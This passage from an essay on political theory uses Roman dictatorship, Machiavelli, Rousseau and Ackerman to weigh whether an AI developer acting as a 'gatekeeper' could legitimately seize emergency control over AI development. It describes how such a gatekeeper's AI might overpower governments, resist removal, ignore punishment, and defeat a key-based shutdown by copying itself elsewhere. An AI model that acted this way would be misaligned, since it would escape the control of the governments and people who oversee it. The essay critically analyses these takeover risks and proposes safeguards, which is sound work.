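A supporter of decisive action could use the first half of this argument, since the world's institutions are slow. But Machiavelli concludes that a republic should create the office before the emergency, and a developer that acted without one would set the bad example he warns about. He also praises Venice, where a few citizens could settle urgent matters at once if they all agreed. He probably meant the Council of Ten, which Venice set up in 1310 to deal with a revolt. The council shows that a state can act quickly without a single ruler, but it became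 permanent within fifty years.

In *The Dictatorship*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau agrees that rigid laws can ruin a state in a crisis, but would suspend them only when the country's existence is at stake. If the government merely needs to act faster, he thinks it should concentrate power in one or two of its members and leave the laws in force. It should name a dictator only if the laws stand in the way, and the dictator can then do "anything, except make laws".

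Rousseau insists that a dictator's term be very short and that nobody be able to extend it. In the crises that call for a dictator, he says, the state is soon either lost or saved, and once the need has passed the dictatorship "becomes either tyrannical or idle". A short term also leaves the dictator no time to plan anything beyond his task. He contrasts the dictators with the decemvirs, ten officials whom the Romans chose for a year and who tried to stay in office.

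Rousseau thinks the Romans of the late Republic were wrong to fear the dictatorship, because a dictator in the city was weak compared with a general. The danger came from Rome's armies abroad, and Sulla and Caesar both took power by marching their armies on the city. A gatekeeper would be both dictator and general, because the AI it used to carry out its task would also be a force that nobody could resist.

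### Sulla, Caesar and power that replaces a constitution

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years. Sulla revived the title in 82 BC after winning a civil war. He had an assembly appoint him, with no fixed term, to write laws and reconstitute the state. Caesar held the office several times, received it for ten years in 46 BC, and became dictator in perpetuity early in 44 BC. *The Roman Dictatorship* (2022), on the history blog ACOUP, notes that he held that title for only two months and that the Republic had by then been effectively dead for years. This supports Machiavelli's view that the title did little of the damage to the Republic.

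In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino describe emergency power on the Roman model as conservative, meaning that its purpose is to remove a threat and restore the constitution as it was. The holder may temporarily suspend ordinary rights but may not permanently change the legal order. In 1921, Carl Schmitt had similarly distinguished a dictator who defends an existing constitution from one who creates a new one. Sulla belongs to the second type, even though he resigned, because he left Rome with different institutions.

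Scholars disagree about whether even the conservative type is safe. The political scientist Clinton Rossiter thought the Roman dictatorship was the most successful emergency institution in recorded history. *Constitutions of Exception* (Katz and McCubbins 2018) argues that clauses that allow a constitution to be suspended threaten democratic stability. Neither view lends much support to a gatekeeper acting on its own authority, because it would lack even the legal basis that such clauses provide.

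A gatekeeper that stopped one dangerous project and then withdrew could plausibly claim to be conservative, because it would leave national constitutions alone and only remove a danger to them. But each state currently decides for itself what its developers may build. A gatekeeper that kept making this decision for all of them would be more like a founder than a dictator, because it would be creating a new world order and no world authority exists that could appoint it or take its power back.

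### Machiavelli's founder

Machiavelli argues in an earlier chapter of the *Discourses* (I.9) that a person who founds a republic, or wholly reforms one, must act alone. His main example is Romulus, the legendary founder of Rome, who killed his brother Remus and consented to the killing of his co-ruler, Titus Tatius. Machiavelli holds that the result excuses such a man's otherwise blameworthy acts, provided he used violence to mend things and not to spoil them.

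Machiavelli thinks that many people together cannot design good institutions because their opinions differ too much, but that once they know the value of what they have, they will not readily give it up. He concludes that one person should design the institutions and many should maintain them. Soares similarly doubts design by committee and wants a small group to then hand over the future.

Machiavelli excuses the founder only if he leaves power to many and not to an heir, who might use for ambition what the founder had used for good. As evidence that Romulus meant well, Machiavelli notes that he immediately set up a Senate to advise him and kept for himself only the command of the army and the right to convene the Senate. John Stuart Mill sets a similar condition. Kalyvas, in *Dictatorship*, quotes him as "far from condemning" absolute power in the form of a temporary dictatorship when the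 need is extreme, but Mill excuses the dictator only if he uses all of that power to remove whatever keeps the nation from being free.

For someone considering decisive action, the first difficulty with Machiavelli's excuse is that it depends on results he cannot know beforehand. If two founders had the same plans and evidence, but one succeeded and the other left a tyranny, only the first would be excused. Later generations can therefore use the excuse to judge a founder, but he cannot rely on it as permission when he acts.

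Machiavelli's own examples show that a founder also cannot guarantee the order that comes after him. King Cleomenes of Sparta killed the ephors, the officials who could have stopped him, to restore the city's ancient laws. Machiavelli admires him, but Macedon soon defeated Sparta and the reform failed. Sulla strengthened the Senate and took away most of the tribunes' powers. By 70 BC the tribunes had recovered them, and later generals learned from him that an army could take Rome.

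Even Romulus's founding took a long time to produce a republic. By the traditional dates, he founded Rome in 753 BC and the Romans expelled their last king in 509 BC, 244 years later. Machiavelli thinks the transition speaks well of Romulus's institutions, because the Romans only had to replace the king with two consuls. But they could do so only because a group of nobles was able to drive out the king. If Romulus's heirs had commanded an AI that could defeat any revolt, his Senate could have remained an advisory body forever. People under a gatekeeper might never get the chance the Romans had to turn their founder's institutions into a republic.

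Machiavelli himself doubts that the right person will come forward, because a good man will rarely seize power by bad means, even for a good end, and a bad man who has seized it will rarely want to use it well (*Discourses* I.18). The same selection would apply to taking control of AI development, and the most scrupulous developers would probably drop out first.

Rousseau's answer in *The Social Contract* (II.7) is that whoever frames a people's laws should have no power over the people, and he praises Lycurgus, the lawgiver of Sparta, for giving up the throne first. For AI, this would mean that an actor that had stopped the dangerous projects should not also design the authority that takes over from it. A founder could still fail to hand over power after meeting this condition or Kant's, which requires whoever compels others to enter public law to come under that law too.

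### Conditions that could be met in advance

The Roman practice suggests five conditions for emergency power over AI. They concern who appoints the holder, whether the task can be finished, who decides that the emergency is over, who can remove the holder, and whether the holder's power can be undone. Governments could settle the first three before an emergency.

A Roman consul had to name someone else as dictator, so nobody could take the office simply by declaring an emergency. Machiavelli adds that the consuls made the choice because they would have to obey the dictator, and people resent a loss less when they impose it on themselves. Governments that would have to accept an emergency authority over AI could agree on who may call for one and who may hold the post. Nobody who makes the appointment should hold the post. They could still appoint a puppet, however. In 249 BC the consul Publius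 Claudius Pulcher, told to name a dictator after losing a naval battle, chose one of his own lowborn subordinates, who resigned only because of public outrage. The agreement should therefore let other governments reject a nominee.

Emergency power should also be granted for a task that its holder can finish. Shutting down an AI that has escaped onto the internet, or closing a particular data centre, has a recognisable end. Preventing anyone from ever building a dangerous AI has no such end, so Rousseau's claim that the state is soon lost or saved does not hold in that case.

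As Rome's wars became longer and more distant, the Romans stopped using dictators and extended the commands of generals who governed provinces. In *The Prolongation of Military Commands Made Rome Slave* (*Discourses* III.24), Machiavelli names these extensions as one of two causes of the Republic's fall. Soldiers who served under one man for years became loyal to him and forgot the Senate, so Sulla and Caesar found armies willing to follow them against Rome. A gatekeeper that had to keep preventing new projects would be in the same position as these generals. To avoid this, governments could give the emergency authority only tasks that can be finished and leave lasting regulation to a permanent body that answers to them.

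The third condition is that someone other than the holder should decide when the emergency is over. Anyone in Rome could see whether an enemy army had left, but most people would be unable to see whether a dangerous AI project remained, and a gatekeeper would control much of the evidence. Governments are already tempted to keep emergency powers longer than necessary. The French constitution of 1958 lets the president take exceptional powers on his own judgement, after consulting others. President de Gaulle did so in April 1961, when several generals rebelled in Algiers. The rebellion collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September.

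One safeguard is to make the power lapse unless others renew it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a legislature should have to renew emergency powers every two months, first by a simple majority and then by 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. An AI emergency authority could work under a similar rule, provided that its overseers had their own inspectors and did not rely on its reports. However, governments with just over a fifth of the votes could then end the authority after six months, even if they only wanted to restart their own dangerous projects. Someone who expected the danger to last for decades would find that unacceptable. The rule suits a temporary emergency, which is another reason to give lasting regulation to a different body.

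### Conditions that fail once the gatekeeper is superior

Somebody must be able to remove the holder of emergency power. The Romans kept their other offices in place during an emergency, and the tribunes' victory over Manlius shows that this could work. A gatekeeper could also leave every parliament and court in the world in place. But the tribunes succeeded because Manlius needed the citizens he was trying to recruit, and the offices would have been useless against a ruler who needed nobody. A gatekeeper able to overrule governments could usually also defeat them if they tried to remove it.

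Punishing the holder afterwards raises the same difficulty. In 63 BC the consul Cicero had several conspirators executed without trial to save the city from a coup. The Romans honoured him and later exiled him. Rousseau thinks they were right to do both, since Cicero had saved Rome and broken its laws. But the Romans could exile him only because he had left office and others in the city were strong enough to enforce the law against him. The model is attractive for a developer that sincerely believes it must act without authority, because it could do what it thought necessary and then accept its punishment. However, a gatekeeper that kept its power could ignore any sentence it disliked.

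Undoing the gatekeeper's power would be harder still. A dictator could not make laws, so the old laws resumed when he left. A gatekeeper would change the world physically, perhaps by destroying its rivals' computers, scattering their staff and taking over the factories that make advanced chips. If it resigned ten years later, others might need years to rebuild, during which anyone who kept a copy of the gatekeeper's AI could take control again.

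Destroying that AI would remove this danger but might leave nobody able to stop a new dangerous project. Giving it to a successor would make the successor the new gatekeeper. The remaining possibility is to divide the AI and its equipment among several parties, none of which could use them alone. That would probably be the best outcome, but the gatekeeper would have to agree to it when nobody could force it to.

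### Promising to leave and being made to leave

If nobody can enforce a gatekeeper's promise to leave, its subjects remain under its power until it chooses to go, even if the promise takes the form of a signed treaty, a published date or an oath. Rulers do sometimes give up power when nobody can compel them, as Sulla did when he resigned. But his opponents remained under his power until that day, because he could have chosen to stay.

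Suppose the gatekeeper in the worked comparison is 30 per cent likely to leave willingly after ten years, well short of the 49 per cent needed for decisive action to reduce domination. If other people could force it out half the time when it refused, its chance of leaving would rise to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 per cent. If its AI cut their chance of success to 5 per cent, its chance of leaving would be only 33.5 per cent. The outcome therefore depends more on the gatekeeper's promise to leave when it is better able to resist removal.

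An enforceable limit, unlike a promise to leave, also makes the gatekeeper's domination less intense from the start. If other people can end its power, it has to take account of their objections while it rules.

Outsiders might be able to enforce a limit on the gatekeeper without being stronger than it overall. For example, the AI systems that enforced the ban might run only on computers that shut down every six months unless several governments entered keys that the gatekeeper had never held. The gatekeeper would still decide alone until each deadline, as a Roman dictator did during his term, but nobody would have to trust it to stop. The limit would fail if the gatekeeper could copy the systems onto other computers, or if an AI capable of defeating every rival could also bypass the keys. The governments' engineers would have to test for both weaknesses before the systems were powerful enough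 to resist them.
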